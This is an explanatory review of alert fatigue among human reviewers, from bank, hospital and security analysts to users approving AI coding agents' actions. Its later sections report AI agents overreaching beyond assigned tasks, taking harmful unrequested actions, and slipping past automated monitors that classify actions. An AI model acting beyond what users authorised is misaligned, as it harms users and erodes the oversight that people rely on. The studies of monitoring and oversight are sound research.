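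Developers report large gains from such models. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* describes a test on one bank's data in which the proposed model removed 80% of false alerts and kept over 90% of true ones. If 98% of 1,000 alerts were false, this would leave 196 false alerts and at least 18 of the 20 true ones, so about 92% of the alerts analysts read would still be false. The review *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) reports that a model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB cut manual reviews by 51% but missed 20% of suspicious cases.

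These tests show how software sorts alerts, but very little about how people treat them. None of these papers reports whether analysts take longer, look less closely or make worse decisions after years of false alerts. Such effects are reasonable to expect, given the volume of alerts and the lack of feedback, but there is much less evidence of a cry-wolf effect among bank staff than there is that they handle many false alerts.

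### Wrong risk scores in child welfare

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced software to help the staff of its child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. It gave most calls a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the people involved. If a child's score for the risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". The call screener could still decide against an investigation if a supervisor agreed.

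The county later discovered that the software had been calculating some scores wrongly, often because it had read entries in a family's history as zero. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this mistake to study how screeners responded to wrong scores. They recalculated the scores the software should have shown and compared them with the scores it did show and the screeners' decisions. Their data covered 11,802 calls between January 2015 and December 2017, including calls from before the county began using the software.

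Screeners investigated 66% of the cases the software labelled mandatory and overrode the label in the other 34%. They overrode 43% of the mistaken labels. Because the 34% covers both mistaken and correct labels, they must have overridden less than 34% of the correct ones. An organisation that tracked only the overall rate might have worried that staff were disregarding one in three high-risk labels, when some of those overrides corrected the software's mistakes.

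Screeners were even better at noticing when a score was too low. When the software showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

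The screeners had not rejected the tool either. Before it arrived, the county investigated 58% of the calls that the software, working correctly, would have labelled mandatory. Afterwards it investigated 71% of them. The overall investigation rate was about 45% in both periods, so the screeners were choosing different families rather than more of them.

A "wrong" score in this study is one that differed from what the software should have calculated. Even the correct score could be a poor guide to a child's safety. Screeners also didn't have to notice the software error. They had heard the call and could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were accurate even where the software had misread them. A screener who relied on those sources would often have made a decision closer to what the correct score would have suggested.

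Access to better information doesn't guarantee that people will use it. The medical students in the prescribing experiment had a drug reference on screen but missed most of the dangerous drugs when the software gave no warning. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that experience helped the hotline staff, who had learned to make these decisions before the software existed. They ask whether screeners hired later would do as well. The results cover the tool's first 17 months, so they may not apply to those later screeners.

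### Comparing the workplaces

The four groups of reviewers worked under very different conditions.

| Reviewers | What they could see for themselves | Volume | How they learned of errors | Consequences of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Air traffic controllers** | The aircraft on radar | Five alerts in 18 minutes at the Washington tower | Usually within minutes | A collision |
| **Public health reviewers** | Charts of the data, but far too many to read | Tens of thousands of alerts a day | Later reports of an outbreak or data error | An overlooked outbreak or error |
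| **Bank analysts** | Customer records and transactions | Large, and mostly false | Rarely, and often late | Undetected crime and trouble with supervisors |
| **Child-welfare screeners** | The call and the family's records | About 11 calls a day in the study | From investigations, but seldom for calls they dismissed | Harm to a child |

Independent information seems to explain the most about how reviewers responded to wrong flags. Controllers and screeners could judge a case without the software, so they could disregard a wrong flag without also disregarding the correct ones. Laboratory participants behaved similarly when they could check an alarm. The public health reviewers could also look at the underlying data, but not at millions of figures a day. In practice, reviewers need enough time to use their own information on the cases they review.

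Volume and precision are separate problems. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports 315 conflict alerts in 11 months in the upper airspace over West Africa, or about one a day. A controller can look into one alert a day without neglecting much else, even if it is almost certainly wrong, but nobody could look into 20,000 a day.

Feedback affects whether reviewers' opinions of a system stay accurate. A controller soon learns whether two aircraft were really in conflict, but a bank analyst, like a cybersecurity analyst, may never learn that a dismissed alert was correct. Unjustified distrust could therefore last for years.

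The severity of a miss only partly explains how well reviewers respond to flags. Misses are grave in air traffic control and child welfare, where reviewers used their judgement well, but also in hospitals, where some nurses answered alarms slowly. Fear of a miss may keep people checking, but they also need enough time and information to check properly.

The four workplaces differ in too many ways to show which condition matters most. The researchers also measured different things, and only Wickens and colleagues directly compared responses to true alerts at higher and lower rates of false ones. Controllers could handle false alerts well partly because they rarely needed the true ones. But an organisation gains most from flags when its reviewers could not have found the cases themselves, and if independent information matters as much as it appears to, those reviewers are also the least able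 to tell a good flag from a bad one.

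## Interviews, surveys and reports of ignored warnings

Response records show whether a reviewer dismissed a flag, but seldom why, so researchers have to ask. The answers don't always match what the records suggest. For example, some of the reviewers who dismiss flags fastest say they aren't tired of them.

### What junior doctors say about alerts

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026). The doctors used "alert fatigue" to describe several experiences. They had stopped noticing some alerts, which one doctor called "part of the furniture". They recognised others by a title or layout and cancelled them without reading further. Other alerts took effort to interpret, and the doctors consistently described these as tiring.

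Many doctors didn't feel fatigued by the alerts they cancelled on sight, because cancelling them took so little thought. This makes fatigue hard to measure from logs, because a two-second dismissal that looks like fatigue may tire a doctor less than a long pause that looks like careful attention.

Newton and colleagues describe alert fatigue as a continuum, because no doctor reported being tired of every alert and none was entirely unaffected. Fatigue rose during ward rounds, on night shifts and when work piled up. The doctors complained about repeated or irrelevant alerts and about getting many at once, up to ten in a single encounter. They rarely blamed the total number of alerts.

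One doctor said the hospital's record system gave no effective alerts, "so we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". If fatigue is a state of mind, as Newton and colleagues argue, this doctor had none toward those alerts. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses, and by that measure, whether the doctor had it depends on whether they had ever responded well. Either way, the doctor could easily ignore an important alert from that system. Similarly, the laboratory participants reported more trust in alarms that were nearly always wrong than in alarms that were right half the time. People may not mind a useless system once they know it is useless. The doctor still wanted an alert for when all of a patient's blood tests were back.

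Responsibility also affected how people responded to alerts. One doctor was grateful for alerts about discharge medicines because the doctor would be legally responsible for any mistake. Alerts sent to a whole team got less attention: "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job".

New doctors also picked up habits by watching colleagues complain and click through alerts. They could form a low opinion of the system before they had counted any true or false flags themselves, whereas in the learning model described earlier, reviewers form their opinion from those counts. Some came to distrust alerts in general after seeing many irrelevant ones. A mistake or a change of role could make a doctor careful again, but the old habit tended to return.

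Some of the doctors thought they could recognise a useless alert at a glance. The interviews can't show whether they were right, because Newton and colleagues did not observe the doctors at work or examine their alert logs.

### What security analysts mean by a false positive

Many large organisations have a security operations centre, a team of analysts who investigate alerts about possible computer attacks. In earlier interviews by Kokulu and colleagues, such analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem, which surprised researchers who had assumed the opposite. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) tried to explain this by surveying 20 practitioners and interviewing 21 staff at seven centres.

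In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. But respondents were evenly split on whether intrusion detection systems were inadequate. The 99% in the paper's title comes from one lead analyst, who estimated the share of false positives at one centre and added that "we still have to look at them".

In the interviews, analysts seemed to use "false positive" both for alerts with no real security event behind them and for what one interviewee called benign triggers, where the software correctly detects what it was looking for but there is a legitimate reason for it. For instance, a rule may correctly flag computers running a vulnerable version of Java that the company knows about and keeps for business reasons. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of the 99% were benign triggers. This is plausible,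 but it rests mainly on the experience of an analyst at a different centre, and nobody classified the alerts behind the estimate.

The two can also be hard to tell apart. One customer of a security provider sold a piece of furniture that the analyst thought was a folding "drop table". "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, and attackers sometimes enter it in a website's forms, so each sale set off an alarm for that kind of attack. The rule matched the right words, but there was no attack, so these were false alarms by the definition used here. The Java alert was correct if the software is meant to find vulnerable versions, but false if it is meant to find attacks.

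### Three attacks among 14 million alerts

The figure of about 0.01% that Ndichu and colleagues cite for alerts linked to true attacks comes from one research institution, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has a nine-member security team. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues sorted the center's network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause.

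| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Successful attack** | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| **Failed attack attempt** | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| **Benign trigger** | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| **Unknown** | 3,422,763 | 24% |

This system's precision depends almost entirely on what counts as a correct alert. About 1 alert in 13,000 was correct if only successful attacks count, but at least 76% were correct if the software only had to detect what its rule describes.

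The 1,114 alerts came from three incidents in 20 months, so analysts met real attacks less often than that number suggests. One break-in through a misconfigured database produced 1,101 of them. Without that incident, the share of alerts that came from real attacks would have been about one in a million.

Nine people could not have read about 24,000 alerts a day, and they didn't have to, because an automatic system blocked the addresses behind the failed attempts. The 0.01% is therefore a share of all the alerts the monitoring tool generated, not just those an analyst opened.

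The alerts were still very useful to analysts. Of the 11 successful attacks known from 2018 to 2022, the team discovered seven through this monitoring tool and learned of the other four from account owners or other people and tools. These figures leave out any attack that nobody noticed, so the real detection rate may be lower. Yang and colleagues also warn that the centre's network is unusually open, because outside researchers connect to it from all over the world. A company with a closed network might see a very different mix.

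### Why harmless alerts still cost trust

Analysts usually can't tell that a correct alert is harmless until they have investigated it, so a benign trigger can take as much time as a false alarm. Often a colleague knows the missing fact. Analysts at one centre investigated a surge of unusual traffic and found that the networking team, who sat next to them, had installed a new security tool without telling anyone. At the supercomputing centre, the address with the most days of apparent attacks (573) belonged to a test scanner that a member of the security team had set up and never documented.

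Better detection would not solve this, because the alerts are already correct, as most of the heart-rate alarms on the Philadelphia ward were. An analyst who learns from experience that alerts about outdated Java rarely need action may well dismiss the one about a machine that an attacker is exploiting.

It may also be impossible to remove such alerts without losing real ones. The furniture seller's security provider couldn't switch off the poor rule because it also covered genuine attacks.

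Analysts had less respect for alerts that gave no reason. One said that commercial tools often gave only a one-sentence description without disclosing their logic, so analysts had little basis for trusting them. The same analyst had "high respect" for alerts that combined several sources of evidence, and others preferred rules they had written for their own network. Those rules may have been better, since the analysts who wrote them knew the network, but people also tend to think well of their own work. Alahmadi and colleagues did not compare the accuracy of these rules with that of the commercial tools.

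Some analysts passed on alerts they doubted. Those who worked for outside security companies described pressure to report anything suspicious to the customer, for fear of looking incompetent or incurring fines. This protects the analyst from blame for a miss but leaves the customer's staff to deal with the false alarms.

Ndichu and colleagues list ways analysts cope with too many poor alerts, including suppressing whole categories, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the tools' severity scores. Analysts who sort by score distrust most alerts but still trust the software's ranking of them. Both attitudes would help an attacker whose activity gets a low score.

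Interviewees may have been reluctant to admit such habits, because senior managers helped to arrange the interviews and one organisation had several staff interviewed together. People may also be unable to describe how they decide. For *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. Analysts who say they dismissed an alert because the tool is unreliable may therefore be describing what they believe about the tool rather than what led them to dismiss the alert.

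### A survey of ignored alerts

For Splunk's *State of Observability 2025*, Oxford Economics surveyed 1,855 IT operations and engineering professionals in nine countries. Of these, 13% said they often or always ignore or suppress alerts, and 73% said they had experienced outages because of ignored or suppressed alerts.

Splunk, which is part of Cisco, sells software for monitoring computer systems and paid for a survey whose findings help to sell it. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, but "ignore or suppress" covers both an engineer who leaves a warning unread and one who sensibly silences duplicates during planned maintenance. In its country summaries, Splunk also describes the 13% as people who "miss" alerts, which could be accidental. By contrast, ITPro's *IT teams are battling a surge in outages over missed critical alerts* describes the equivalent British figure, 15%, as staff "deliberately"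 ignoring or suppressing them.

The 73% figure is probably less alarming than it sounds. Only 11% said such outages happened often or always, so for most of the others they must have been less frequent. Respondents also didn't estimate how many ignored alerts had been harmless, and without that number nobody can tell whether ignoring alerts was a bad policy or a reasonable one that occasionally failed. Most respondents keep services running rather than look for intruders, so the survey is only indirect evidence about security analysts.

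### The Target breach

Attackers entered the network of Target, an American retailer, on 12 November 2013 and later stole details of about 40 million payment cards. Press accounts and later academic papers often present the breach as a textbook case of alert fatigue, though the company's own account is less clear.

Mulligan (2014) explained how Target's monitoring worked in *Written Testimony* to a Senate committee. Software reduced more than a billion logged activities a day to a few hundred events for security staff, who opened dozens of cases daily for further assessment. Those events included some of the intruders' activity, which staff evaluated. The team decided it "did not warrant immediate follow up", according to a Target spokeswoman's statement quoted in Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms*.

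According to *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff compiled largely from press reports, Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server around 28 November. A newer detection tool, FireEye, raised urgent alerts about the same server on 30 November and again around 2 December, when the attackers began sending stolen data out. One alert had the generic name "malware.binary". FireEye could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had not enabled this. The company learned of the theft on 12 December, when the Justice Department called.

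Overload alone doesn't explain this well, because the staff did reach the alert and make a decision about it. Unclear responsibility may have contributed. According to a press account that Alahmadi and colleagues cite, a team in Bangalore noticed the alert and passed it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted, though this suggests that someone in Minneapolis had the job of deciding. Distrust, the most popular explanation, could be right. Alahmadi and colleagues say that security centres commonly disable automatic responses because false alarms have made staff wary. The Senate staff, however, only suggested that employees might have taken the alert for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming", and gave no figures for how often it did. The public evidence supports little more than that someone misjudged a vague warning, and that claim comes from a company with a strong interest in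 showing that its staff had not simply ignored it.

In *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, Schneier (2014) quotes a press account that describes the alarms as "impossible to miss". They are easy to spot once one knows which were real. If staff saw 300 events a day, they would have seen about 9,000 between the break-in and the Justice Department's call. Judging the staff's decision fairly would require knowing how many of the other events looked just as alarming but were harmless.

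The volume of alarms might better explain why staff dismissed warnings at Neiman Marcus, another retailer that attackers broke into. *Target ignored its own warning system* (Dissent, 2014) mentions almost 60,000 alarms there that staff viewed as false positives, though the report is second-hand.

### The 3CX compromise

The case of 3CX, which makes internet phone software, provides better evidence of distrust. In March 2023, customers who installed its desktop app infected their computers with malware that attackers had planted in the app. SentinelOne (2023), a security company, reported that its products detected a spike in suspicious behaviour by the app from 22 March, and blocked and quarantined the installers.

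Goodin (2023) reports in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* that a customer asked on 3CX's forum that day whether anyone else was getting these alerts. Other users discussed the alerts as possible false positives, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms* (2023). One suggested that 3CX ask SentinelOne about them. Techdirt adds that a 3CX representative replied that there were too many antivirus providers to call them all, and invited the customer to post whatever they learned. The attack became public on 29 March, when several security companies published warnings.

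3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, later denied that the company had ignored the alerts. In an email to The Register, quoted in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), he said staff had checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus products. The scan found nothing malicious, so they considered the alert a false positive, which Galea said was "not unusual for VoIP apps" (internet phone software). They checked again a few days later and got the same result. This account is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement, in a forum post reported in ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware attack*, that the issue had reached the company on the evening of 29 March.

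By Galea's later account, this was a fairly pure case of the cry-wolf effect. Earlier alerts about such apps had been false, so staff assumed that this one probably was too. That was a reasonable starting point, and they did check, but the clean result was weak evidence. Antivirus products often miss new malware, so a clean result is likely whether or not the file is dangerous. Suppose that 1 in 100 such alerts is true, and that VirusTotal would clear 95% of newly infected apps and 99% of harmless ones. A clean result then lowers the chance of infection only from 1% to 0.96%, and repeating the check adds almost nothing. SentinelOne's products had reacted to the app's behaviour, which needed a different kind of check.

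The alerts were first dismissed out of distrust, but the dismissal probably lasted a week because responsibility was unclear. Customers had the alerts but couldn't inspect how 3CX had built the app. 3CX could, but its representative treated the alerts as a matter between customers and their antivirus companies. These accounts contain no evidence of overload. 3CX now has a forum section, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where it promises to monitor reports and raise them with the company whose product produced the alert.

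### Correctly ignored alerts

Journalists and legislators investigate dismissed alerts that turn out to be true but have little reason to investigate false ones, so dismissal looks like a mistake in almost every published case. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute gives a rare counterexample from the same week as the 3CX attack, when Microsoft's Defender software wrongly classified many links to the video-call service Zoom as malicious. A security team that applied 3CX's reasoning to those alerts would have been right.

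To find out how often reviewers are wrong to ignore a flag, an organisation would therefore need to draw a random sample of dismissed flags and have someone investigate each one without knowing how it turned out. Collecting more reports of disasters would not show this. At the supercomputing centre, almost all the alerts in such a sample would be ones that analysts were right to ignore, and the sample would have to be very large to include even one from a successful attack.

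## Approval requests and account flags at AI companies

Like security analysts, people who use AI agents get many alerts about things that turn out to be harmless. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files or sending messages. Before some actions, it stops and shows a permission prompt asking the user to approve or refuse. The prompt is a flag and the user is the reviewer, so clicking "approve" without reading is like dismissing an alert unread.

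A user's click to approve an AI agent's request is harder to interpret than an ignored hospital alarm, because the record looks the same for two different causes. The user may approve without reading because the prompts have nearly always been pointless, which is the cry-wolf effect, or because the agent has nearly always been right, which is closer to automation bias.

### How often users approve

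Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default for approval of each file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the figure was 97% by August 2026.

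Many users admit that they don't read permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests, and let them choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 had used the "Always Allow" button just to make prompts go away.

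Others avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often skipping the prompts did no harm.

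### How automated screening replaced most prompts

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, which hands most approval decisions to software. As Anthropic describes it, an action goes through these steps:

1. The software allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and actions covered by narrow permissions that the user has already granted. It suspends permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code.
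2. It allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and undo them later.
3. Every other action goes to a classifier, a language model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons through the case before making a final decision.
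5. If it still blocks the action, the agent learns why and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve an action it shouldn't.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two checks together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second check raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, in a set of just 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user.

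If the classifier judged 100,000 actions, of which 100 were dangerous, the quick check alone would catch about 93 of these and wrongly block about 8,500 others. With the second check, it would catch 83 and wrongly block about 400. This is better than raising the threshold alone would achieve. Signal detection theory's measure of sensitivity, d′, rises from about 2.9 to 3.6, although an estimate from 52 cases is rough. Only 17% of the blocks would be correct, which would soon wear out a human reviewer, but here a false alarm usually means the agent has to try again.

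OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, built a similar system for its programming agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a confined environment where the agent can work without permission. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. A second AI agent reviewed them instead, approving 713 and denying seven. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

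Sandboxes account for much of the reduction in prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut prompts by 84%. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every Claude Code plan also started by default in auto mode, which uses automated review, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

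### What a high approval rate shows

An approval rate of 97% is, by itself, poor evidence that users have stopped reading requests, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that many click reflexively. If 1 request in 100 deserves refusal, a perfectly attentive user approves 99%. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which examined every request, approved 99% of the 720 it received. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of nearly a million actions by agents using the company's models, found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

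Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which shows that they still pay attention to some of the agent's requests. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different one, and a plan contains far more to disagree with than a single command.

Better evidence would come from how users respond to requests already known to be dangerous. It would also help to know whether users spend longer on riskier requests, whether they refuse less often as a session goes on when the requests stay equally risky, and what an expert finds in a random sample of approved actions.

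Through a research vendor, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Since most testers approved a harmful request, high approval rates can't be explained only by requests being harmless.

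The experiment probably exaggerates how careless developers are with their own work. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had little to lose and, under the expected-value rule, less reason to check. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and its account doesn't include how often the testers or auto mode refused safe commands in the experiment.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain this decline, but so could a difference between testers, if those who clicked through fastest were the most likely to reach 50 prompts. Testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in the session, so habituation during the session can explain only a small part of their failure to refuse them. Some testers may have already developed a habit of approving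 prompts while using other software.

Some users may not have understood what they were approving. Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. A user who can't work out what a command will do gains little by reading it carefully. Describing the consequences in plain language might solve this problem, whereas showing fewer prompts would not.

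Experienced users may also approve more because they supervise differently. In Anthropic's autonomy study, newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The share of turns (stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This fits a survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 69% of practitioners said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary.

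This is a sensible way to supervise work that can be undone. It is much less useful when an agent deletes something without a backup or sends private data to an outsider, because the harm is done by the time the user notices. Interruptions are also weak evidence that users are watching for danger. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

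Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Still, this result agrees with the experiment, and I would be surprised if clicking through prompts as users typically do turned out to be safer than auto mode. But Anthropic itself called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who carefully check every action.

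### The argument that agents wear down their overseers

Automated screening still leaves some decisions to people. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents makes people worse at those decisions, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". They say good oversight requires attention, an understanding of what the agent is doing, and enough skill to recognise a mistake. In their account, agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them, so users fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Users also get less practice at the work the agent now does, so their skills decline, leaving them least prepared for the rare cases where they most need to step in.

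User fatigue could make approval requests even harder to review carefully over time. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems on signs of user approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may favour agents that present their work that way.

The evidence is more direct for some steps than for others. Decades of research on automation support the claim that people lose track of a system they only monitor, and developers describe the same experience with programming agents in interviews. The evidence for lost skill is less direct, coming from studies of other kinds of automation and an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is quite different from supervising an agent. None of the work Mitchell and colleagues cite appears to have followed people who approve agents' actions for months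 and tested whether they got worse at it. They present the training loop as a possibility, not something they have observed.

The best reply is that companies should interrupt people less often and choose the interruptions better. If the approval prompts are the problem, removing the pointless ones should leave users with more attention for the rest. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and their proposals include setting limits within which an agent can act without approval and letting it finish a unit of work before the user reviews the batch. But they doubt that better tools are enough, and also want breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI.

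In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether fewer prompts help. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven were overreach, actions beyond the assigned task such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI reviewer passed on, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

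| | Average prompts | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **User decides every action** | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| **AI reviewer passes on some actions** | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| **User sets rules in advance** | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the second group, the share of prompts that concerned overreach rose from 39% to 70%, but participants blocked no more of it, so better precision alone didn't make them more careful. The third group did worst, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the assistant asked about.

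The study isn't a decisive test of the reply, though. Participants finished it in about 11 minutes, so they had little fatigue that fewer prompts could relieve. Some may also have welcomed the overreach. At least 84% of those asked in each group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but not very alarming.

A longer test would need to measure how well people judge the few requests that still reach them. In OpenAI's example, the user decides three cases after the agent has taken thousands of actions the user didn't see. The user may give those three cases full attention, or may have lost track of the work and approve them anyway. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and tracking whether review times or refusals fall. Planted errors would be more informative, because refusals may also fall when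 an agent improves.

### Account bans and appeals

AI companies also use software to flag people who may be breaking their rules. Here the reviewer, if there is one, works for the company, and the person flagged may lose their account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026. The earlier figures below come from the page's January 2026 and 2025 editions and its predecessor, *Platform Security* (2025).

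| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **July–December 2024** | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| **January–June 2025** | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| **July–December 2025** | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| **January–June 2026** | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

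Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. The software may have become less accurate, or appeal reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a ban. The mix of cases may also have changed, since Anthropic bans accounts for reasons as different as repeated policy violations and signing up from an unsupported country. Because so few banned users appeal, these figures don't show how many bans were mistaken.

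Anthropic's figures don't include the number of flags behind the bans, the share of bans that a person reviewed first, how often reviewers dismissed a flag, or a breakdown of bans by reason. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), published under the European Union's law on online services, says Anthropic uses classifiers built on its Claude models for detection and enforcement, but doesn't describe human review of bans. On appeals, Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users only that its Safeguards team "can further investigate".

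A rough calculation suggests that people don't examine most bans individually. The 2026 figure averages about 63,000 bans a day. Reviewing each for two minutes would take about 260 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Reviewing each appeal for ten minutes would take about 46 people. Anthropic could employ that many, but the sudden rise seems more likely to come from automatic bans, perhaps of fake accounts in bulk.

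OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic about the number of bans and somewhat more about who reviews them. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government requests and child-safety reports, but no worldwide totals for bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI reports complaints separately for the European Union, but those data are hard to compare with Anthropic's because they cover only EU users and, as OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains, count some warnings as suspensions.

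OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 stated that findings of violations that could lead to account termination typically came from manual review by trained staff, and that a person reviewed each appeal. It gave no error rate for terminations. OpenAI's current description, *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), is less specific, stating that staff "may review" flagged content and that the company "may reassess" a decision when a user appeals.

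## What appeals reveal about flags and their reviewers

When someone appeals a reviewer's decision, another person usually looks at the case again. Appeals can therefore provide evidence, missing from override records, of whether the reviewer was right. That evidence is limited because people appeal only a small share of decisions, and an organisation may reverse one for reasons other than a mistake.

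### Denials of care in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private versions of Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before some kinds of care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

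Of every 1,000 denials, 115 led to an appeal. Insurers overturned 93 of these, or about four in five, and upheld 22. This doesn't mean that four in five of all denials were wrong, because nobody tested the other 885. If insurers decided every appeal correctly, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all the untested denials were right, to 97.8%, if they were all wrong.

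Even this wide range depends on the assumption that appeals always reach the right answer. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify it, in which case the first reviewer could have been right to refuse. The true share could be below 9.3% if some reversals did not correct a mistake, or above 97.8% if insurers wrongly upheld some denials.

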